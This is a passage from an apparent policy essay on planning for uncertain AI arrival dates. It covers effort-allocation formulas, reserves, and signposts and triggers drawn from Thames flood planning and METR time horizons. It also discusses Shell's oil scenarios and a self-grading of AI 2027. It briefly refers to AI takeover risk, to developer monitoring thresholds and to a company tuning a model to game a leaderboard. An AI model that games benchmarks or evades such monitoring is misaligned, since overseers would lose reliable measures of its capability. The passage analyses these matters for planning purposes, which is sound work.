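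Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions, and concluded only that both kinds of work deserve attention, with a weak case for giving more to early arrival. The estimates came from eight people for the first ratio and five for each of the others. Replacing the 10 with the lowest answer, 1.4, reduces the first model's result from 3.3 to about 0.5. Since 2015, forecasters have raised the probability they give to early arrival, which strengthens the case for preparing for it, but far more people are now doing that work, which weakens the case.

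Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) updates the comparison for AI that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two Forethought researchers separately guessed how good the future would be for each date if AI did not seize control from people. Both put 2035 highest, at about 1.3 and 1.5 times the value for 2027. Early arrival leaves more risk that a handful of people take power, and they think late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case. Leaving aside how likely each date is, focusing on 2027 rather than 2035 makes sense only if people could reduce the risk of AI takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case.

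Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year, and resources can grow in the meantime. The community that funds much of this work has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5 over nine years. People trying to improve the future in other ways should mostly look ten years or more ahead. The note presents all this as rough, and its researchers say a different date might have come out highest if they had made the estimates on another day. The distinction between workers and funders depends less on those guesses and is probably the more useful result.

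Slow research may be useful even if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This helps only if those AI systems are trustworthy and have time to finish the work before the danger comes. It also applies only to work that can be handed over unfinished, such as the ministry's notes on how to test AI, and not to a half-built laboratory.

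False alarms can also damage credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort built on early arrival would look silly if AI did not come on schedule, and that people would then ignore warnings about a later date. A minister who announces that advanced AI will arrive by 2030, but privately gives it a 30% chance, has by that estimate a 70% chance of being publicly wrong. When a reader asked how to put a probability distribution into ordinary words, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

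### The allocation rule

These arguments can be combined in a simple formula. Divide the future into periods. For each one, let p be the probability that AI arrives then, x the effort spent preparing for that case, and v the benefit, if AI does arrive then, of doubling that effort. If every doubling is worth the same, returns are logarithmic and the expected benefit is the sum over all periods of

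p × v × log₂(x)

One more unit of effort in a period adds a benefit proportional to p × v / x. In the best split, this added benefit is the same for every period, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving effort from one period to another. Each period's share of the effort is therefore proportional to p × v.

| Arrival | Probability (p) | Value of a doubling (v) | p × v | Share | Share if early effort is half as effective |
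|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 50% | 33% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 33% | 44% |
| Late | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 17% | 22% |

Early arrival gets half the effort, despite having only a 30% probability, because better preparation is worth most there. The last column is for a planner who thinks early arrival is half as tractable, perhaps because governments would have no time to pass laws. That reduces v for the early period from 3 to 1.5, and its share of effort from a half to a third.

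The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 units of work to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Going from 10 units to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, the same gain as going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes a thousand times as much additional work. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits should often follow roughly this pattern.

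The pattern fails when planners know more about the problem. Doubling spending on a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would hardly change the chance of supplying it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might change that chance noticeably. The formula also gives some effort to every period for which p and v are above zero, because it treats the first tiny amount of effort as enormously valuable.

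If few people are preparing for early arrival, the formula already assigns more effort to it by dividing by x. A planner who also raises v because the area is neglected counts neglect twice and will spend too much on it. The shares apply to everyone's combined effort, including what others will do before AI arrives. Suppose the ministry has 100 units to divide, and other agencies will spend 10 on the early case, 20 on the middle one and 20 on the late one. The total of 150 should split into 75, 50 and 25, so the ministry should contribute 65, 30 and 5. If the other agencies respond by cutting their own spending, the ministry has to recalculate the split.

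### Projects that come whole

The rule assumes that any amount spent on either period brings some benefit. Suppose the only useful preparation for late arrival is a laboratory that costs 40 of the ministry's 100 units, and nobody else is spending anything. The 17 units that the rule allows for late arrival would be too little to build the laboratory, so spending them would bring no benefit.

The ministry then has to compare whole packages. Without the laboratory, it would split the 100 units between the early and middle cases in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, or 60 and 40. The laboratory takes 40 units, leaving 36 and 24 for those cases. Each amount falls to 60% of what it was, a loss of 0.74 of a doubling, so the expected benefit falls by (0.9 + 0.6) × 0.74, or about 1.1. The laboratory is useful only if AI arrives late, which has a probability of 0.3, so its benefit in that case must be at least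 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7, to justify buying it. The ministry could reasonably buy the laboratory or leave it out, but it could not reasonably spend 17 units on it.

A career is also hard to divide. Someone can't spend 17% of a working life on a PhD and expect 17% of the benefit. It makes more sense for individuals to specialise according to their skills and for funders to watch the field's overall balance, which is also how Ord applies his argument. A young researcher might reasonably begin a six-year project while believing AI will probably arrive before it is finished, if the possible benefit is large and enough others are preparing for early arrival.

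### When a reserve is worth keeping

Under Staged, the ministry holds back 30 units so it can decide later what to buy. Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, compared with the best choice available now.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 60% chance of early arrival and a 40% chance of late. If the ministry spends the 30 units now, they are worth 60 points if they went on the right case and nothing if they went on the wrong one. If it waits for a clear sign, it loses nothing should AI arrive late, but in an early arrival the money buys only a fraction f of what it would have bought before. The expected values are:

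- **Spend on early arrival now:** 0.6 × 60 = 36
- **Spend on late arrival now:** 0.4 × 60 = 24
- **Wait:** 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 × f = 24 + 36f

Waiting is best if f is above one third. If f is a half, waiting is worth 42 points, so the option value is 6. If f is zero, waiting is worth 24, the same as spending everything on late arrival today. A ministry that keeps a reserve it can't use quickly is therefore betting on late arrival, even if everyone involved thinks it is staying neutral.

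When the ministry played through Early acceleration, f was close to zero because the money came too late to buy much. Approving the money's release in advance and keeping specialists on call would both raise f. Without these measures, the reserve has little option value. Ord made the related point that people can redirect money, political influence and committed supporters once they know which danger matters most. Money is the easiest of these to store, but supporters who already know the subject may be more useful in a crisis.

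Waiting can have drawbacks even if AI arrives late. If the ministry postponed its six-year institution until January 2029, it would mature in January 2035, too late for the 2034 arrival in Steady rise. Unspent money can also be lost. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled how fast philanthropists should spend and concluded that they should probably be spending more now. It named the FTX Foundation as an important funder, whose money disappeared when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

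The ministry should hold money in reserve only if it expects to learn something that would change how it spends the money, and if it can still buy something useful after learning it. A reserve for hiring specialists already under contract meets both conditions, but one for founding an institution after the first large incident does not.

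## Setting signposts and triggers

The ministry can use its reserve well only if it decides in advance what would make it spend the money. It needs signposts to watch and a trigger value for each at which it will act or hold a review. Flood planners have used both for more than a decade, though at a much slower pace than AI will allow.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older methods for making plans that have to last for decades. One grew out of Dewar's assumption-based planning and provides the signposts, triggers, and hedging and shaping actions. The other provides a way to work out which actions can follow one another, and when.

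Planners identify each action's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting the plan's objectives. The action's sell-by date is when those conditions arrive. This date differs between scenarios, and the estimate only has to be roughly right. For example, planners might expect a dyke to be high enough for about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60.

They then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where planners could switch to another action. In an example by Haasnoot and colleagues, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. B lasts about five years. C lasts the century in all but one scenario, where planners would have to switch again. A scorecard lists the costs and side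 effects of each route, so a decision-maker might still choose C and watch for the scenario in which it fails.

The finished plan specifies which actions to take now, which early steps will keep later options open, and which actions to postpone until a trigger fires. When one does, planners can defend the plan, adjust it, take advantage of an opportunity or reassess everything.

The map also shows which choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the Netherlands' fresh water. They thought the existing plan would last about 30 years, and improvements to it another 10. After that, engineers could let the lake rise with the sea, or build large pumps and keep it at its present level. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions and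 offer the exercise only as a first, tentative test.

On the ministry's map, the small team reaches its tipping point when its tests no longer fit the newest systems, perhaps at the end of 2030. The institution can't take over until January 2033, which leaves a two-year gap unless the reserve pays to renew the team.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, has run an adaptive plan for London and the Thames Estuary since 2012. The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that the agency closes against very high tides. A fact sheet, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), lists the thresholds:

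| Measure | Threshold | Work to finish before then |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise the defences upstream by 0.5 m |
| Water level at Southend-on-Sea with a 0.1% chance in any year | 5.24 m | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Water level at the barrier with a 0.1% chance in any year | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1–1.5 m |

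The limit on closures leaves enough time between them to maintain the barrier. The work has to be complete by the time the water reaches any of the three thresholds, so planners project when it will reach each one and count back. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the improved or new barrier has to be operating by 2070. Design and construction take so long that the agency has to choose between the options by 2040. Until then, it will need rights to the land for every option.

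The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. At the first full review, sea level was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed, so the agency kept the 2070 date. But *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream defences should be raised sooner. The agency moved the deadline for raising them from 2065 to 2050.

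It also moved the deadline for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. For the downstream defences, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives a planning time of 10 to 15 years, up from five. In its first decade, the agency therefore learned much more about how slowly it could act than about the sea. The ministry will probably underestimate its own lead times too.

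Someone planning for AI can copy the structure of this plan but not its timetable, because an indicator that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

### The lead-time rule

Suppose an action takes L months to have an effect and an indicator doubles every D months. The indicator doubles L/D times while the action is under way, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). For the action to be ready when the indicator reaches the danger level, it has to begin at

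trigger = danger level / 2^(L/D)

The obvious indicator for AI is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system succeeds at 50% of the time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do 160-hour tasks, or about a month of full-time work. If an action takes 18 months and the horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon will double 4.5 times, growing 22.6-fold, before the action is finished. The trigger for starting is therefore a horizon of 160/22.6, or about 7 hours. If doubling takes 7 months, the trigger is about 27 hours.

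Both doubling times come from METR's work. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reports METR's original estimate of seven months, based on six years of models. More recent estimates are near four months.

The same rule gives very different triggers for the ministry's other actions:

| Action | Lead time | Trigger if doubling takes 4 months | Trigger if doubling takes 7 months |
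|---|---|---|---|
| Call in specialists already under contract | 2 weeks | 147 hours | 152 hours |
| Hire a small team | 1 year | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| Pass a law on access to developers' systems | 2 years | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Build the institution | 6 years | 2 seconds | 8 minutes |

The last row shows that triggers are useful only for actions that take no more than a few doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Even with the slower doubling time, the ministry would have had to start its institution before o1 came out. It can't use a current reading to decide when to begin, so it has to decide from probabilities and payoffs.

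L also has to include every delay between when AI crosses the trigger and when somebody acts. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and may publish much later. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them. If these delays add six months to an 18-month action and the doubling time is four months, the trigger falls from 7 hours to 2.5 hours.

### Reading METR's time horizons

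Lee reports METR's estimates as about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The leading model in between had reached about 6 hours, so a 7-hour trigger would have fired in February. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months.

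If a work week is 40 hours, the 27-hour trigger has fired as well. The danger level is two doublings away, or 8 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. An 18-month action begun now would be ready in time only if each doubling took 9 months or more.

These readings are much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Until its latest update, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes to locate that point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.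 Once a model can do most of those five, the suite has almost no tasks left that can show where the curve crosses 50%.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range, or 3.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty about the model's place on the trend spans about 15 months. Modelling assumptions also affect the estimates, but less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent estimates by up to 20%, equivalent to little more than a month of progress.

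METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty in its title. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour warning about the earlier suite doesn't automatically apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

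A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI can direct research. It may be better evidence about the ministry's problem, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

Critics doubt that we can infer much from the chart about any kind of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are artificial. For example, few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's internal data on real tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

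If Witkin and Naam are right, the ministry should set its danger level higher on METR's scale, since an AI with a 160-hour horizon could do less in a real network than its score implies. Raising the level tenfold, to 1,600 hours, adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster pace. The extra time would matter a great deal for hiring a team but make no difference to the institution, whose trigger would still be only 22 seconds.

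### RAND's indicators and its warning about tripwires

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five areas, most of which help to separate the competing causal models of an AI transition:

| Area | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorisation doesn't help with | Whether current methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Whether AI is speeding up its own development |
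| Economic use | Adoption beyond pilot projects, and productivity | How long capability takes to change the economy |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government-assessed tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether AI can carry out dangerous tasks or only knows about them |

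They advise against using these indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

The same review nevertheless recommends concrete triggers for reassessment. Governments should revise any plan that assumes a late arrival if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research. The two pieces of advice are compatible because one is about when to start a reassessment and the other is about when to start a response. But at a four-month doubling time, one and a half doublings would occur during a six-month reassessment.

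If-then commitments go further by having a developer or government name a dangerous capability (the "if") and the measures it will take when AI reaches it (the "then"). Mengesha and colleagues find these commitments attractive because they settle who will act, and how, without anyone having to predict when. They also list weaknesses in the commitments that AI developers have adopted voluntarily: thresholds differ substantially between developers, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that AI has crossed one, and competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

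The history Sarma and colleagues cite supports either side. Governments may have done little after those milestones because the milestones didn't matter much, or because nobody had committed in advance to a response. Such a commitment would help only in the second case.

### A disputed threshold in 2026

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. As on the Thames, the work has to be complete by the time the threshold is reached.

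In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and invited METR to check. Based on 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled by October, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

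Whether Anthropic has reached the twofold threshold depends largely on whether it applies to the total speed-up or only to the part that AI causes. The central estimate of the total speed-up is right at the threshold. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which makes AI's part 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit, and that is not quite enough. On either reading, the range of estimates extends both below and above the threshold. Anthropic could also have been right in August and then crossed the threshold by October.

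The commitment gave METR a definite claim to test, and Anthropic shared more internal data than METR had expected. But Anthropic defined the threshold, decided which outsiders got access, and redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. A government could not have used the published version to show that the company had to act. The check also took so long that a quantity doubling every four months would have grown by more than half in the meantime.

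This is a single case, but it suggests that Sarma and colleagues are right about disputes over thresholds, and that an automatic response would not have prevented this one. A better remedy is to write down how to measure whether the threshold has been crossed, who will measure it, and what happens when the range of estimates includes the threshold. For an urgent, reversible step, the rule could be to act unless the whole range lies below the threshold.

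### Gamed measures and false alarms

A measure becomes less reliable once companies compete on it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other's time horizons. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and that this version was quite different from the one it released. Tests also become less useful as AI masters them. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored close together near the top. The RAND table listed FrontierMath among the tasks on which AI was well below experts in early 2026, but AI had largely mastered it by September.

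Tests are harder to game if their questions are kept private and changed regularly. Using several kinds of evidence also helps, although combining them involves a trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI will arrive within 18 months. Suppose also that each of two signposts fires 90% of the time if it will and 20% of the time if it won't, and that their errors are independent.

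| Rule | Chance of missing a real arrival | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Act when one chosen signpost fires | 10% | 66% |
| Act when either fires | 1% | 54% |
| Act only when both fire | 19% | 90% |

The ministry can take cheap steps, such as calling in specialists, when it sees either signpost, and wait for both before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse. In practice, a second signpost adds less than an independent one would, because two measures of AI progress often rely on the same tests or the same company's data.

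### Who acts

Someone must also have the power to respond promptly to a trigger, and in the play-through the ministry had no such person. Even on the Thames, where the thresholds are clear, landowners and other partners told the Environment Agency to explain better who was responsible for what. The agency can't raise the defences alone, so it has to settle those responsibilities with its partners years before the higher defences are needed.

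The ministry should therefore name one official for each trigger, give that official the money and legal powers beforehand, and set a time limit for any review. The official should still be free not to act, which leaves the room for judgement that Sarma and colleagues want to protect, but should have to give reasons in writing.

### Three signposts for the ministry

Under Staged, the trigger for hiring the ministry's first team was a horizon of 20 hours, assuming a four-month doubling time. Horizons are already near 40 hours, so the ministry can't wait for a signal before hiring that team. It uses the signposts below to decide what to do afterwards. Their values are invented, like the rest of the example.

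| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress inside leading developers, measured by an outside evaluator | A central estimate of 3 times the earlier rate at one developer, or 2 at a second | Delay the institution's building contracts and spend the money on enlarging the team | The minister, within two weeks | The institution may open a year late |
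| Incidents involving AI agents | One agent disables a public service, and nobody can establish who directed it within 48 hours | Call in the 20 specialists and release the reserve | The head of the testing team, alone | A few weeks of specialists' time and some of the reserve |
| METR's time horizon, compared on the same set of tasks | Less than one doubling a year, two years running | Move half the remaining reserve to the institution | The minister and the finance ministry, at the annual budget | Less money for an early crisis |

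The time horizon is a signpost for a plateau, since most of the warning it could give of an early arrival has already come. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eight-fold in a year, so growth of less than two-fold would be a large change. The ministry should still wait for a second year of measurements, because they are noisy and money spent on a building is hard to recover.

The research signpost is the most informative of the three, but it is also the easiest to lose, because METR could measure Anthropic's progress only by invitation. If no leading developer gives an evaluator access for a year, the ministry should hold the review as though the trigger had fired. It should also recalculate the lead times every January, because after the first round of hiring it will know whether hiring a team really takes a year.

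## What a scenario is worth when its forecast proves wrong

When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream know roughly what is coming. Wack used this example to explain "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. The flood reaches Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Suppose an official in Benares orders an evacuation. The order rests on five separate claims:

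- **Mechanism:** rain upstream makes the river rise downstream.
- **Order of events:** Rishikesh floods before Allahabad, and Allahabad before Benares.
- **Date:** the water reaches Benares in seven or eight days.
- **Magnitude:** the river rises by, say, three metres.
- **Action:** families who move to higher ground this week will be safe.

A scenario might forecast a flood on a certain date and lead families to move to higher ground. If the flood takes ten days to arrive, the date is wrong but the evacuation was still right. If the river rises six metres, the date may be right but the higher ground may be under water. If engineers upstream divert the flood, the mechanism behind the forecast fails and the families have moved for nothing. The evacuation can also fail even if the forecast is right, for example if the only road washes out first.

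When a forecast proves wrong, it gives a planner much less to fall back on than a scenario does. Wack recalls that in the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%, which left anyone who had relied on the figure alone with nothing to plan from.

### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Wack's team at Shell expected oil prices to rise steeply because no country with large reserves had an economy that could use the money from selling them quickly. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would do better to leave oil in the ground than to pump more and bank the proceeds, which inflation would erode. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, and American production of natural gas had stopped rising. Most producing countries would reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976.

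In the main scenarios of September 1972, the disruption came in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate the Teheran agreement, which set how much their governments took from each barrel. In these scenarios, prices were much higher by the end of 1975.

The shock came roughly two years early. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and some of its allies. By January the official price of Gulf oil was about four times its level at the start of October.

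The date was wrong, and so was part of the order of events, because the price rose before most producers had reached their limits. The mechanism held up better. An Arab embargo in 1967 had done little damage because other countries could still pump more, but by 1973 hardly any spare capacity was left. Wack's team had not written a war into its scenarios, although the 1973 scenarios treated political accidents as something to expect sooner or later.

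Shell's actions mostly didn't depend on the date of the oil shock. Early in 1973 the planners warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers to prepare for slow growth. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently. The planners also simulated a shock before, during and after an ordinary recession, so they prepared for a deeper slump than they otherwise would have.

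The shock's early arrival still did harm. Managers would have had 39 months from September 1972 if the shock had come at the end of 1975, but they got only 13, and most had done little by then. The two phantom scenarios, which Shell used to measure the regret of preparing too soon, did not help with this error because the shock came late in both.

Later writers have been more careful about the story. Harvard Business Review (2013) says Wack and his colleagues foresaw the crises of the 1970s only "to some extent", and that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. In the popular version, Shell rose from seventh to second place among the oil majors. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, a weak source because it is a site of reading notes, repeats the claim but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios caused the rise. Other causes are plausible, since a company's rank also depends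 on how much its rivals lose when governments take over their oilfields.

Napier Collyns, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, pointed out that the original insights came from years of research and repeated drafts. According to strategy+business, he complained that other companies have often reduced the method to a workshop of three or four days, after which people go back to business as usual. If he is right, Shell's experience is evidence for Wack's analysis of the oil market, but not much evidence for a short workshop on AI.

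### AI 2027 and its dates

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, and said they aimed to predict accurately and were not recommending the scenario. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. AI takes over coding by about the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, while China tries to catch up.

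In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains where the dates came from. They were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that median had moved by the time they published. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of both men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

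| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither man's median forecast was therefore 2027, the year in the title, when the scenario was published. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but a long tail of later dates can make the median later than the most likely year.

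In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
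| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, or in late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

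The 0.65 depends a good deal on how the predictions are scored. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, largely because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The length of coding task that AI can do grew at a pace of 1.04 against a typical curve from the authors' model, but only 0.66 against the curve they first published, which contained an error. The estimated speed-up of AI research scored especially low. One of the authors said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

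By August the pace looked better: *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. But the update also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the comparison, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one.

The scenario's technical forecasts have so far been more accurate than its political ones. Much as it predicted, AI agents in 2025 were impressive but unreliable, struggled to gain wide use and changed programming first. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also held up well. But in the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that this does not seem to have happened. The update counts public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error, although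 it suspects that the survey used to measure it was a poor choice. So far, the scenario would have helped a government more in planning for automated coding than in planning its diplomacy.

The authors are grading their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, though they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Forecasters in a survey on AI progress in 2025 made similar mistakes. They expected a year-end SWE-bench score of 88%, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. A missed benchmark forecast is also little evidence about whether the scenario has the mechanism right. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out, two people can expect the same scores and disagree about AGI because one of them thinks the scores mean less.

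In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Based on METR's investigation, the AI Futures Project's latest estimate is that AI makes overall AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. These measures are not quite the same, but they are close enough that Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sceptics reply that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. AI appears to be speeding up AI research, as the scenario requires, but nobody yet knows whether this will lead to the explosive growth in the scenario's second half.

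### The argument over the timeline model

The dates in *AI 2027* came with a simulation, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal took it apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The model's authors gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which the length of task that AI can do doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

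4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do infinitely long tasks by about the start of 2029, no matter how short its tasks were in 2025. One reader reran the simulation with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. In that run, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

Titotal also found that the authors had fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark but left the result out of the simulation and used their own estimates instead. Six different curves arguably fit the historical data. Some put a superhuman coder less than a year away, one put it up to ten years away, and one implied that it would never arrive.

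Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, corrected a graph and withdrew one of their arguments. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, since Lifland's revised models still gave it a roughly 25–40% chance. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's challenge but argues that its demand for a close match with past data is excessive in several places.

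Most of these criticisms apply to the dates and the authors' confidence in them, and don't show that AI can't speed up AI research. Titotal is confident that software improvements alone won't cause an explosion, but the critique examines only the timeline model and offers no argument for this. The main practical advice is to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could do serious damage if the forecast is wrong.

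*The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticism but disputes the advice. It argues that people who refuse to act on a bad model still rely on a model, usually the unspoken one that life will go on as before. Most people are doing nothing about AI, and a few years of lower savings is a modest price for a hedge. In AI governance, the best plan for an early arrival may differ so much from the best plan for a late one that no robust plan exists.

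This reply is persuasive about inaction, but it doesn't show that any particular flawed model is better than none. Successive editions of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output, and the numbers probably made the idea seem better founded than it was. The decision determines how good a model has to be. The ministry's best choice stays the same for any probability of early arrival from 20% to 58%, so even a crude model might be enough. A ministry whose best choice changed at 30% would need a much better model if its estimate were near that figure.

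### What 2026 Looks Like

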